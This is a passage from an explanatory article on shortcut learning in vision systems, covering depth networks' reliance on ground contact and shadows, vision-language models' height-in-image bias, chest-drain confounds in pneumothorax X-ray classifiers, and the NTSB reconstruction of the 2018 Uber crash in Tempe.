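A network that uses the ground rule also has to know where the horizon is. In their 2019 preprint *How do neural networks see depth in single images?*, van Dijk and de Croon compared the true horizon in 1,892 KITTI images, measured with a laser scanner, with the horizon implied by MonoDepth's estimates of the road surface. For each pixel that the true horizon moved, the estimated one moved by only 0.60 pixels on average. They then cropped images at different heights to imitate tilting the camera up or down by two to three degrees, and the figure was 0.71. It would have been 0 for a network that assumed a fixed camera and 1 for one that corrected fully for the tilt.

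The other three networks also underestimated the tilt, and in all four the estimated distances to obstacles changed with the tilt. Suppose a car brakes, its nose dips, and everything in the image moves up by 10 pixels. If a network that estimates distance from where an object meets the ground corrects for 60% of the shift, an error of 4 pixels remains. It would then place an object 15 metres away at about 16 metres, and one 50 metres away at about 60.

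### A dark edge as the sign of an obstacle

Estimating distance from where an object meets the ground should work for any object, but MonoDepth sometimes failed to detect the object. When van Dijk and de Croon pasted a fridge and a dog into a street scene, the depth map showed both as flat road. After the researchers drew a black shadow beneath them, the network detected both, although it detected the fridge only up to the gap between its two doors.

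Further tests suggest why the shadow mattered. Removing the colours from KITTI images raised MonoDepth's average relative error only slightly, from 12.4% to 13.0%. Filling each object with the average colour of its class raised the error to 24.4%. The network still detected a car after the researchers erased everything inside its outline. When they erased the bottom edge, it detected the two sides of the car as separate thin objects.

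The next experiment varied the thickness and brightness of the bottom edge of a pasted shape across 60 backgrounds. A completely black edge at least 13 pixels thick gave an average distance within 10% of the estimate for a realistic shape. A white edge did not, although it contrasted with the road about as strongly, so the network relied on darkness more than contrast.

In KITTI, nearly every car has a dark shadow underneath it, so the shadow is a convenient marker for where the car meets the road. MonoDepth seems to have learned one correlation for finding that point and another for estimating distance from it. If the shadow cue fails, the network's output shows an empty road, which may be more dangerous than showing an obstacle at the wrong distance.

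The fridge and the dog are single examples, and an object pasted without a shadow looks unnatural in other ways too. The test with 60 backgrounds is stronger evidence, but van Dijk and de Croon acknowledge in the preprint that their results come from one network, MonoDepth, and one dataset. The published version extended the tests of position and tilt to four networks trained with different kinds of signal, but still used KITTI images. The researchers could not say whether the behaviour came from the lack of variety in the training images or from the design of convolutional networks.

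### When something hides the feet

The following example shows what the ground rule implies for partly hidden people. It is not a measurement of any network.

The person at 15 metres touches the ground 79 pixels below the horizon. Suppose a wall hides the lowest 0.8 metres of their body. The lowest visible point is then 0.85 metres lower than the camera, so it appears 720 × 0.85 ÷ 15 = 41 pixels below the horizon. If the network takes that edge as the point of contact, the ground rule gives a distance of 720 × 1.65 ÷ 41, or about 29 metres.

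Hiding the lowest part of an object multiplies its estimated distance by Y ÷ (Y − h), where Y is the camera's height and h is the height of the hidden part. The error therefore grows quickly as h approaches Y.

| Hidden from the ground up | Lowest visible point below the horizon | Distance given by the ground rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 79 pixels | 15 m |
| 0.4 m | 60 pixels | 20 m |
| 0.8 m | 41 pixels | 29 m |
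| 1.2 m | 22 pixels | 55 m |
| 1.65 m | 0 pixels | infinite |

Checking the answer against the size rule might not expose the mistake. The visible part of the person is 46 pixels high. If the network treated that as the full height of a 1.75-metre adult, the size rule would give about 28 metres, which is nearly the same wrong distance. A network could avoid the error by using the size of a part that is still visible, such as the head, or by recognising that the feet are hidden.

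The network can also underestimate the distance. If the wall is 12 metres from the camera and the network treats the wall and the person as one object, it uses the foot of the wall as the point of contact and places the person at 12 metres. In the tests by Onyenweaku and colleagues, depth estimates for hidden pedestrians often shifted towards the occluder's depth in this way. For a car deciding whether to brake, underestimating the distance is usually safer than overestimating it, though it can cause unnecessary braking.

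### Depth networks since 2019

Mortimer and Wünsche (2023), in *How Do Vision Transformers See Depth in Single Images?*, repeated several of the tests on DPT, a network built largely from transformer layers. DPT still relied on where an object meets the ground, but less than MonoDepth did. It also corrected better for camera tilt, and it detected the fridge with or without a shadow.

Their slides state that apparent size is not a depth cue for DPT, while Mortimer and Wünsche's blog post reports that size contributes to DPT's accuracy. Both could be true if changing only an object's size has little effect on the estimate, but the estimate is better when the size fits the object's position.

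In a test close to the occlusion example, Mortimer and Wünsche pasted in only the inner section of a car, without its bottom edge. Both networks placed it about 2 to 4 metres further away than the whole car, and they suggest the higher point of contact could be the reason. The direction of the shift matches the ground rule, but nothing stood in front of the car, so the test does not show what happens when a real wall hides part of it.

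DPT's improvement may come mostly from its training data rather than its transformer architecture. Before its final training on KITTI, it had trained on a large mixture of datasets from different cameras, and Mortimer and Wünsche could not separate the effects of the data and the architecture. More varied training images should weaken a fixed link between image row and distance, because the same row then corresponds to different distances. According to *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image* (2026), a survey, early networks trained on indoor scenes failed on driving scenes and vice versa, while the latest ones learn from tens of millions of images and work far better on unfamiliar scenes.

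Many driving datasets still come from cameras at a single height. In *CHARM3R*, Kumar, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained detectors that draw three-dimensional boxes around objects from one image. The training scenes were simulated from a camera at car height, and the researchers then tested the detectors with the camera higher or lower. For one detector, GUP Net, average precision fell from 53.8% to 7.2% with the camera 0.76 metres higher, and to 9.5% with it 0.70 metres lower. Replacing only the estimated distances with the true ones raised these scores to 39.0% and 34.8%, a larger improvement than they got from correcting any other single box property they tried.

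The errors went in the direction expected if the detector linked each image row to a fixed distance. Objects appear lower in the image when the camera is higher, and the detector placed them too near, by 0.63 metres on average. With the lower camera, it placed them 0.53 metres too far away. But these errors are much smaller than the ground rule alone would produce. If the camera were raised by 0.76 metres, a network using only that rule with the original height of 1.65 metres would place an object 15 metres away almost 5 metres too near. GUP Net therefore probably also used other cues, unless the averages leave out the worst cases, such as vehicles it missed altogether.

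As a remedy, Kumar and colleagues calculate a second distance from the camera's actual height and the point where the object meets the ground, then average it with the network's own estimate. In their tests, the two estimates had errors in opposite directions, which partly cancelled. The remedy still depends on the point of contact, so it offers no obvious protection when something hides an object's base.

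When a network misjudges the distance to an object behind an obstacle, the hidden point of contact with the ground may not be the cause. In *Plausible Is Not Proven*, Ali, Rayyan and colleagues (2026) audited eight depth networks, mostly on indoor images, using a program that labeled failures with likely causes, such as an object's edge or a reflective surface. The labels agreed with the consensus of five human raters only about as often as expected by chance. Of four tests that edited images to remove the supposed cause, only one supported the label. Showing that hidden feet cause an error requires covering them in a controlled experiment, as it does for hidden legs.

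### Vision-language models and height in the image

Vision-language models learn from everyday photographs taken by many cameras, so they cannot rely on a single camera height. But in these photographs, things further away on a floor, a table or a street still usually appear higher in the image.

Min, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Why Far Looks Up*, sorted the distance questions in two benchmarks by whether picking the object higher in the image as the farther one gave the right answer. In EmbSpatial-Bench, the farther object was higher in 80.9% of the questions and lower in 10.7%. In the rest, the two objects were at nearly the same height. In CV-Bench-3D, the farther object was higher in 60.5% and lower in 10.8%. A model could therefore miss every question where the farther object was lower and lose only about 11 percentage points on either benchmark's distance questions.

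The table gives accuracy in percent. Two of the models also appear after extra training on two million examples of spatial reasoning.

| Model | EmbSpatial, farther object higher | EmbSpatial, farther object lower | CV-Bench, farther object higher | CV-Bench, farther object lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 54.7 | 32.6 | 75.5 | 55.4 |
| With extra training | 60.9 | 24.0 | 62.0 | 53.8 |
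| NVILA-Lite-2B | 49.0 | 27.1 | 74.4 | 40.0 |
| With extra training | 60.7 | 41.1 | 97.2 | 93.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 73.3 | 41.7 | 98.1 | 90.8 |

Every model did worse when the farther object was lower. Extra training on spatial data nearly closed the gap for NVILA on CV-Bench but widened it for Qwen2.5-VL on EmbSpatial-Bench, so it does not reliably fix the problem. The largest model still had a gap of 31.6 points on EmbSpatial-Bench. Its gap on CV-Bench was 7.3 points, or only about five of the 65 questions in the minority group.

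Photographs in which the farther object appears lower may be difficult for other reasons, such as an unusual camera angle. Min and colleagues therefore also rendered a tunnel with objects on its floor, walls and ceiling, where height in the image has no fixed relation to distance. Qwen2.5-VL-3B assigned the right answer an average probability of 0.776 when the farther object was higher and 0.360 when it was lower.

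### Cues in conflict

Zou and Marttinen (2026), in *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, tested whether models that make this mistake lack the right information or fail to use it. They asked eleven models from five families which of two objects was closer to the camera. In an ordinary collection of indoor photographs, the lower object was closer in 76.3% of pairs with a clear difference in vertical position, while the larger object was closer in only 58.1% of pairs with a clear difference in apparent size.

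They then rendered rooms containing two simple shapes and set each shape's distance, apparent size and vertical position independently. When apparent size and vertical position both correctly indicated which object was closer, Qwen3-VL-8B chose that object 94.4% of the time. When the closer object was higher and the two looked equally large, its accuracy fell to 42.8%, below the 50% expected from guessing. LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B fell to 7.4%, so it followed the misleading cue almost every time. Misleading position reduced accuracy more than misleading size in eight of the eleven models.

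These scenes are harder than everyday ones because a nearby object placed high in the image can hang in mid-air, where assuming that things rest on the floor would mislead a person too. In real photographs where vertical position pointed to the wrong object, Qwen3-VL-8B was right 75.0% of the time, compared with 89.2% when both cues were right.

### The right answer inside the model

Zou and Marttinen averaged a model's internal features over the image patches of each of two objects and subtracted one average from the other. They trained a logistic regression, called a probe, to predict from this difference which object was closer. They trained the probe on separate scenes where neither size nor vertical position predicted distance, so it could not succeed by learning either cue.

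In the rendered scenes with misleading vertical position, the probe of Qwen3-VL-8B identified the closer object in 99.0% of cases, but the model itself answered correctly in only 42.8%. Even if all the probe's mistakes fell among the model's wrong answers, the correct order could be decoded from the model in about 98% of those cases.

A successful probe does not prove that a model has perceived anything. In *Decodable Is Not Grounded*, Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026) used a probe to read from Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether one object was above or below another, with 94% accuracy. But the model's own answers were right about 59% of the time with the image and 60% with a grey rectangle in its place. Strengthening the signal inside the model raised accuracy by about 20 points in both conditions. The probe had picked up the model's bias toward answering "above".

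Zou and Marttinen ran the same kind of check. In the rendered scenes, their probe's accuracy fell from 99% to 63% with a grey image and to 49% with the wrong image, so the signal did depend on the image. It may still not represent distance in general. The rendered rooms had a light at the camera and fog that thickened with distance, so the probe may have used how bright or hazy each object was. In the real photographs with misleading vertical position, the probe was right 82.6% of the time, less than 8 points above the model's own answers. The large gap between what the model represents and what it answers therefore appears mainly in artificial scenes.

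### Strengthening the unused signal

Zou and Marttinen amplified the signal to test whether it could change the model's answer. The probe defines a direction v in the model's internal features, and the sign of v × (object A − object B) indicates which object the model represents as closer. At one layer, they added a multiple of v to the patches of the object represented as closer and subtracted it from those of the other. The intervention did not use the true answer for the test image, so if the model represented the wrong order, the intervention strengthened that error.

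The intervention raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 42.8% to 71.4% when vertical position was misleading. Amplifying random directions had almost no effect. Telling the model not to rely on the cues lowered accuracy to 36.0%, and giving it a separately computed depth map raised accuracy only to 51.8%. The table shows percent accuracy before and after the intervention for six of the models.

| Model | Rendered, position misleads | Photographs, position misleads | Photographs, both cues right |
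|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 42.8 → 71.4 | 75.0 → 80.6 | 89.2 → 87.9 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 7.4 → 47.0 | 46.5 → 61.8 | 86.2 → 85.2 |
| InternVL3-8B | 23.2 → 48.6 | 54.9 → 53.5 | 84.6 → 84.6 |
| InternVL3-38B | 24.2 → 32.2 | 63.2 → 63.2 | 87.5 → 87.5 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 34.0 → 37.6 | 39.6 → 38.2 | 85.2 → 78.4 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 46.8 → 57.0 | 52.8 → 47.2 | 86.9 → 78.0 |

On photographs, the intervention did not help InternVL3 and made Gemma-4 worse. Most of Gemma-4-12B's new errors occurred when the probe's readout of the order was correct, so a wrong readout cannot explain them. On CV-Bench, the intervention lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 95.7% to 93.5%.

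Even the success with Qwen3-VL-8B on photographs is modest. The 5.6-point gain comes from 8 of 144 pairs, and the model lost 1.3 points on the easier pairs, where both cues were right. If about three-quarters of all pairs are easier ones, the gain and the loss nearly cancel on average.

### Representing the truth but answering from the shortcut

If the lower object is closer in three-quarters of the pairs, a model that answers from vertical position is usually right, so training does little to make it use its better information about distance. But training doesn't force the model to discard that information either, and other questions may require it. The network can therefore answer from the shortcut while still representing the true distances. Similarly, retraining only the last layer on balanced images recovered neglected bird features in Waterbirds.

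If a network has the right information but gives it too little weight, training on balanced examples or adjusting its internal signals may fix the problem. If it never computed the right distance, neither will help, and the network needs different training images or another sensor. The failures with InternVL3 and Gemma-4 do not show which problem those models have, because a probe can find information that the rest of the network cannot use.

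Nobody has made this distinction for partly hidden objects. In Zou and Marttinen's rendered scenes, no object covered another, and in the photographs the boxes around the two objects overlapped by at most 5%. The questions were also only about which object was closer, while a car needs a distance in metres. The same method could be applied to a pedestrian whose feet are hidden by a wall. If a probe gave the correct distance of 15 metres from the network's features while the network's output was 29, the network would be misusing information it already had. If the probe also gave 29, hiding the feet would have removed the information or corrupted it before it reached the features.

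## Collapsed lungs and chest drains in X-ray images

A collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, happens when air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall, and it can be life-threatening. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a plastic tube that lets the air out and is easy to see on an X-ray. Many X-rays of collapsed lungs therefore show a drain, and a network can learn to detect the drain instead of the collapsed lung. But the patients who most need the network's help haven't been diagnosed yet, so they have no drain.

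### Why hospital data link the drain to the disease

A patient with a collapsed lung might have one X-ray that shows the collapse before a doctor inserts a drain, then four more over the next few days to check the drain and the lung's recovery. If all five are labeled "pneumothorax", four of the five images with that label show a drain. Data from more hospitals would contain much the same link between the label and the drain, because hospitals treat the condition in similar ways and could not leave patients untreated to break the link.

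Labelling can strengthen the link between chest drains and the label for a collapsed lung. In several large public collections, programs extracted the labels from radiologists' written reports, and nobody checked every image. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that some images taken after treatment still have a positive label. If the lung has re-expanded, the drain may be the only thing in the image that predicts the label.

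Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021), in *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, counted chest drains in X-rays of patients lying on their backs at a Munich hospital. Drains appeared in 507 of 677 images with one collapsed lung (75%) and 293 of 2,302 images without a collapse (13%). Classifying these images only by whether a drain was present would give an AUC of about 0.81. The established networks they tested, trained on public data, reached at most 0.778.

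### Detection with and without a drain

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) found the problem by examining the mistakes of a copy of CheXNet, a convolutional network trained on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients. A radiologist noticed that many of the collapsed lungs the network missed had no chest drain, and then labelled the drains in the test images.

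The AUC was 0.94 for collapses with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The overall AUC of 0.87 hid this difference, because about 80% of the collapses had a drain. These figures are not quite consistent. If the researchers compared both groups with the same images of lungs without a collapse, the overall AUC should be the average of the two AUCs weighted by group size, which is about 0.91. An overall AUC of 0.87 would imply that closer to 60% of the collapses had a drain.

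They also report that 90% of the network's positive answers were correct in the group with drains, compared with 60% in the group without. Much of this difference could come from the groups' different sizes. If the same false alarms were counted in both groups, a network that detected both kinds of collapse equally well would score 90% in the larger group, with drains, and about 69% in the smaller group, without them. The AUC does not depend on group size, so it is better evidence.

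*Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) closely reproduced the result with drain labels from a different source. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues, 2022) found the same pattern in CheXpert, another public collection.

### Are untreated collapses just harder to see?

Doctors may leave a small collapse to heal without a drain, and small collapses are harder to see. Even a network that ignored drains could therefore do worse on untreated patients.

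The size of a collapse affects how well a network detects it. In *Impact of Confounding Thoracic Tubes and Pleural Dehiscence Extent* (2020), Rueckel, Trappmann and colleagues tested CheXNet on 6,434 X-rays of patients lying down. Its AUC was 0.722 when the gap between the lung and the chest wall was under 1 cm, and 0.818 when it was over 2 cm. But in the 2021 study, untreated collapses were about as large as treated ones.

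| Widest gap | With a tube (507 images) | Without a tube (170 images) |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 cm | 40.0% | 40.6% |
| 1–2 cm | 32.0% | 27.1% |
| Over 2 cm | 28.0% | 32.4% |

One of the networks in that study, an early version called Algorithm 1, had an AUC of 0.767 for collapses with a tube and 0.601 for those without one. Differences in the size of the collapses can't explain this gap. *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* also found that CheXNet did poorly on collapses of every size when there was no tube.

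If small collapses were the only difficulty, tubes in the control images, which show no collapse, would make no difference. In the 2020 study, neither network could separate untreated collapses from controls with tubes. CheXNet's AUC rose to 0.875 when the comparison was between large, treated collapses and controls without tubes. Some controls with tubes may have contained a remaining collapse too small for the radiologists to see, but this is unlikely to explain such a large effect.

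### Erasing the collapse and keeping the drain

These comparisons involve different patients, who may differ in other ways. *RadEdit* (Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues, 2023) instead edits X-rays to remove the collapse and leave the drain in place. It uses a diffusion model, a network that generates images by gradually removing noise. The model was trained on 487,680 chest X-rays. Existing editing methods sometimes erased the drain along with the collapse, because the image generator had learned the same correlation. RadEdit therefore uses one outline to mark what should change and another for what must stay the same.

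In the original collection, only 1% of images showed a drain without a collapse, and the test set contained 16 of them. Editing produced 628 more. A classifier trained on that collection was correct on 93.3% of ordinary test images but only 17.9% of the edited ones. It wrongly reported a collapse in the rest.

Poor editing could also have caused these errors. To check, Pérez-García and colleagues tested a second network, trained on another dataset to outline both collapses and drains. It scored 93.7% on the ordinary images and 81.7% on the edited ones. So the edits probably account for little of the first network's failure, though even the second network's score fell by 12 points.

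This experiment measures false alarms caused by a drain. To measure how often the network misses a collapse because there is no drain, researchers would have to erase the drain and keep the collapse. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (2023) describes a method that makes this kind of edit, adding or removing a suspected shortcut, and measures how much the classifier's confidence changes.

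### Hospital cues and failure at new sites

Networks can also learn to recognise where an X-ray came from. Zech and colleagues found this in pneumonia networks, where one cue was a metal token that identified the hospital.

Suppose 30% of X-rays show pneumonia at one hospital and 2% at another, and each hospital supplies half of the images. A network that recognised only the hospital would have an AUC of 0.76 on the combined images. At a third hospital, where every image comes from the same place, its AUC would be 0.5. Testing on new patients from the original two hospitals would not reveal the problem.

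DeGrave and colleagues found a more extreme case in COVID-19 networks, where the positive and negative images came from different sources. Pérez-García and colleagues used the same design to train a classifier that was right on 99.1% of ordinary test images. They then erased the signs of COVID-19 from X-rays in the positive collection, leaving the markers and other traces of the images' source. Accuracy fell to 5.5% on the 2,774 edited images.

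A second classifier, trained on positive and negative images from the same source, scored 74.4% on the ordinary test and 76.0% on the edited images. The first classifier's near-perfect score therefore seems to have depended heavily on recognising the source, which would be useless at a hospital that X-rays infected and uninfected patients on the same machines.

Testing at a new hospital is less likely to expose a network's reliance on drains, because drains are associated with collapsed lungs there too. The network could still score well overall, and testers would find the problem only by evaluating it separately on treated and untreated patients.

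### Newer models and unreliable drain labels

Models trained on X-rays together with radiology reports also detect collapsed lungs better when a drain is present. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, tested six of these models without further training. They used an adjusted precision-recall score on which random guessing gets 0 and perfect detection gets 1. Five models scored 0.09 to 0.30 higher for collapsed lungs with drains than for those without. The exception, CXR-CLIP, had detected collapsed lungs no better than random guessing in another collection.

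Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, found a much smaller gap for one of these models, MedCLIP. A simple classifier trained on its fixed image features had an AUC of 0.840 among images with drains and 0.812 among images without. But within each group, every image had the same drain status, so drains could not help or mislead the classifier. The small gap is therefore weak evidence that the classifier ignores drains, although it must have learned something else about collapsed lungs to get these scores.

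The drain labels are another problem. In *Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations* (2023), Cheplygina, Damgaard and colleagues had two people without medical training look for drains in 3,709 ChestX-ray14 images labelled as collapsed lungs. Both were certain about 3,543 of them. A detector trained on these labels agreed well with a radiologist's labels on other images (AUC of about 0.90). However, all the images it was trained on were labelled as collapsed lungs.

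Researchers still need drain labels for lungs without a collapse, so Sourget and colleagues trained a similar detector to produce them. Pedersen and colleagues used its labels, which put a drain in 46% of the test images without a collapse. The figure in the Munich hospital was 13%, so many of these labels are probably wrong. Pedersen and colleagues also examined five images by eye and found drains in three that were labelled "no drain". *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) reports 97.1% accuracy for a newer detector, but this too was measured on Cheplygina and colleagues' collection, so the detector's accuracy on lungs without a collapse is uncertain.

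### Looking for hidden subgroups

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues use the term *hidden stratification* for important subgroups that the labels do not distinguish. They propose three ways to find them: labelling subgroups chosen in advance, reviewing the network's errors, and grouping similar images with a program.

They tried the first method on a network that detected hip fractures with an AUC of 0.994. The network found 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones. For the third method, they grouped the images of collapsed lungs by the network's internal features. Drains appeared in 17% of images in the group with the most errors and 84% in the group with the fewest. A radiologist comparing the two groups could have noticed the drains without anyone labelling them first. But the method did not separate the known subgroups in a collection of bone X-rays.

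A failure caused by a hidden subgroup can also be mistaken for another kind of bias. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) investigated why networks detected collapsed lungs better in one sex than in the other. The difference was statistically significant with the natural mix of drains, but not after the researchers balanced drains between the groups, so drains explained much of the apparent sex bias. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) argues more broadly that most medical audits divide patients by recorded attributes, so they can miss unrecorded differences in the images.

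*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes an audit of the internal features of a network trained on X-rays in which every patient with a collapsed lung also has a drain. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, separates the image information into many features. An AI model then rates each feature from 0 for clear evidence of a collapse to 10 for a clear spurious cue, based on X-rays that highlight the areas that activate it. This audit could find a shortcut even when the data contain no patients with an untreated collapse, provided the AI model can tell a drain from the edge of a lung.

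### Remedies and their costs

Rueckel and colleagues reduced the reliance on chest tubes by training a network with outlines showing where the collapse was. Their final network, Algorithm 2, had outlines of all 3,993 collapses in its training data, while Algorithm 1 had outlines for 47% of its positive images.

| AUC | Algorithm 1 | Algorithm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All collapses of one lung | 0.726 | 0.877 |
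| With a tube | 0.767 | 0.892 |
| Without a tube | 0.601 | 0.831 |

The gap shrank from 0.17 to 0.06, and detection improved for both groups. For collapses wider than 1 cm, having a tube no longer made a statistically significant difference to detection. Algorithm 2's training images also came from more hospitals, so the outlines may not explain all of the improvement.

The main drawback of this method is that expert radiologists had to check thousands of outlines. Some collapses were also too small to outline, which may be why the bias persisted in the smallest ones. An advantage is that nobody has to know in advance which shortcut the network might use. Graf, Sitek and Kato (2020) instead built tube recognition into their detection method, and report comparable performance with and without tubes.

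Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, propose a cheaper remedy that adjusts the network's scores after training. In data where drains and collapses go together, a network learns to give patients with drains a higher starting probability of disease. The adjustment removes that advantage:

new odds = old odds × target odds ÷ odds of disease in the patient's group,

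where the group is patients with drains or patients without, and the odds are the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease.

Suppose 75% of training images with drains show a collapse, compared with 25% of those without, and the scores are to be adjusted to a rate of 50% in both groups. A patient with a drain and a score of 0.6 has odds of 1.5. Dividing by 3, the odds of a collapse in training images with drains, gives odds of 0.5, or a new score of 0.33. The same correction raises the score of a patient without a drain from 0.4 to 0.67, so the second patient now ranks above the first. In practice, Kina and Petersen fit a separate correction curve for each group, using validation images weighted to make collapses equally common in both.

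They tested the adjustment on the convolutional network DenseNet and two foundation models, which are large pretrained networks that others can reuse. They built training sets in which 75% of the collapses had drains. In the table, the cue "agrees" when the test pairs collapses that have drains with normal lungs that don't, and "conflicts" when it pairs collapses without drains with normal lungs that have them. The figures are AUCs before and after the adjustment.

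| Network | Cue agrees | Cue conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 0.995 → 0.73 | 0.23 → 0.73 |
| MedSigLIP | 0.893 → 0.757 | 0.568 → 0.874 |
| MedImageInsight | 0.898 → 0.730 | 0.642 → 0.893 |

Before the adjustment, DenseNet scored the normal lung with a drain higher than the untreated collapsed lung in 77% of pairs. Adjusting only the scores raised the AUC to 0.73, so the network must also have learned something about the disease, as the Waterbirds networks had about birds. Retraining the last layer, which worked well on Waterbirds, raised DenseNet's AUC in the conflict test to only 0.45.

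All three networks got worse when the cue agreed with the disease. The two foundation models then did better in the conflict test than in the agreement test, which suggests that the adjustment went too far and favored untreated patients. The method also requires knowing whether each new patient has a drain. The test sets contained only 100 images, half for each comparison, so an AUC of 0.73 has a margin of error of roughly 0.14.

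### Has anyone been harmed?

Rueckel and colleagues found that X-rays showing a collapse waited an hour and a half on average for a radiologist's report, although an experienced radiologist can read one in a minute or two. A hospital could use a network to move urgent images to the front of the queue. If the network relied on drains, it could put patients already treated ahead of those who were not.

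Oakden-Rayner and colleagues warn that a hospital or regulator could approve such a network because of its good overall results, and that this could harm patients. They base this prediction on tests on stored images. Neither they nor Rueckel and colleagues followed patients whose care depended on a network's output, and none of the other drain studies described here documents an injury.

Some COVID-19 networks entered hospital use, according to Pérez-García and colleagues. They cite a review in which Roberts and colleagues found that flawed methods or biases made all the models they identified unfit for clinical use. Harm is therefore plausible, but this evidence doesn't show that it occurred.

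A radiologist may also correct the network's mistakes. *Impact of AI Assistance in Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs* lists chest tubes among the known causes of false alarms, and a radiologist who sees the tube can often dismiss such an alarm. A missed collapse is more dangerous because a low score gives the radiologist no reason to look again. To show that the shortcut harmed someone, investigators would need to find an untreated patient whose low score delayed the diagnosis, then establish that the score was low because the patient had no drain.

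## What road crash investigations show

Crash investigators study collisions that have already hurt someone, whereas the X-ray studies could only predict harm. Investigators can often reconstruct the car software's output before the crash to a tenth of a second, but they seldom establish whether a spurious correlation was responsible.

A car can fail to respond correctly to a person in its path for at least three reasons. A network may have absorbed a *learned correlation*, such as a link between pedestrians and upright bodies, and misread a person who doesn't fit it. Engineers may have built in a *written assumption*, such as a rule for predicting where pedestrians will go. Or the person may be *physically invisible*, because a parked van or blinding sunlight keeps the sensors from recording any usable trace of them. More varied training images may correct a learned correlation, and engineers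 can rewrite a rule. Neither change helps if none of the car's sensors can detect the person, so the car has to slow down in advance or carry a different sensor.

A written assumption can rest on the same regularity as a learned shortcut. If most people cross the road at crossings, a rule that expects this works on nearly every trip and fails for the few who cross elsewhere, whether an engineer wrote it or a network learned it. An investigator can read a written rule or ask its author about it, but usually needs an experiment to find a learned rule, which is spread over a very large number of parameters.

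### Tempe, 2018: no allowance for crossing elsewhere

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the self-driving system's behaviour from data that Uber supplied. The car was a modified Volvo SUV with radar, cameras and a lidar, which measures distances with laser light. It was travelling at about 44 mph in the right-hand lane, and the woman was crossing from its left.

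| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
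| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its tracking history, meaning the positions where the system had already detected it, and from a goal typical of its class. For example, a vehicle in a traffic lane would normally be expected to continue along that lane. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the history and treated the object as new. An object classified as "other" had no goal either, so the software assumed it would stay where it was.

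A straight line through two of the woman's positions in the lost history would have predicted the conflict while the car was still 243 feet away. At the first detection, she was about 10 feet from the central strip. By 3.9 seconds before the impact, she had just entered the left lane, which the road's dimensions put about 10 feet further on. At that pace, she would cross the 13.6-foot lane in another 2.4 seconds and reach the car's lane about 1.5 seconds before the impact, which is when the log first shows her partly in it. Stopping within 243 feet takes less than half of the braking the system was permitted to use.

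The design also gave pedestrians an explicit goal only when they were near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, the software could use a pedestrian's observed movement to predict that they would cross, but only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, and it never classified the woman as one.

Accounts differ on whether the crosswalk rule also caused the wrong labels. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reported that the system could not classify anyone as a pedestrian unless they were near a crosswalk, and one sentence in the NTSB's description of the crash can be read that way. But in its analysis, the NTSB says the system could identify pedestrians but would not assign them the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. If so, the rule affected only the predicted path, and something else caused the changing labels.

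A learned correlation is one possible explanation. Perhaps most people next to bicycles in the training data were riding them, or most pedestrians had nothing large beside them. This is a guess, because the NTSB did not examine the training data and remarked only that identifying objects is difficult for any automated driving system. The label "bicycle" was close to correct, and if the software had kept her earlier positions with that label, it could still have predicted that she was about to enter the car's lane.

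The NTSB found no obstructions between the car and the woman, and radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, so physical invisibility does not explain the crash. She appears on the camera recordings only in the last two seconds, but investigators who visited the site at night found visibility considerably better than one of those recordings suggests.

Several safeguards then failed. When the system detected the emergency, it held back the brakes for one second as a precaution against false alarms. After that, it was designed to brake hard only if this could prevent the collision altogether. The operator, who was supposed to take over, was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. Uber had also disabled the emergency braking that Volvo builds into the car.

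Volvo later simulated how its own system would have responded to 20 variations in the woman's walking speed and angle. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to under 10 mph in the other three. These simulations assumed ideal sensors, so they are weak evidence of how reliably Volvo's system would have recognised her. Thatcham Research, a British test centre, provided better evidence by driving a standard car of the same model towards a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

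There is therefore strong evidence that assumptions written into the software contributed to the crash. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed and to allow for people crossing anywhere. Neither change requires a network to recognise people better. Uber could have noticed before the crash that people didn't always use the crosswalks, because its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and its operators told investigators that they occasionally met people crossing elsewhere.

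### San Francisco, 2023: legs detected but not recognised

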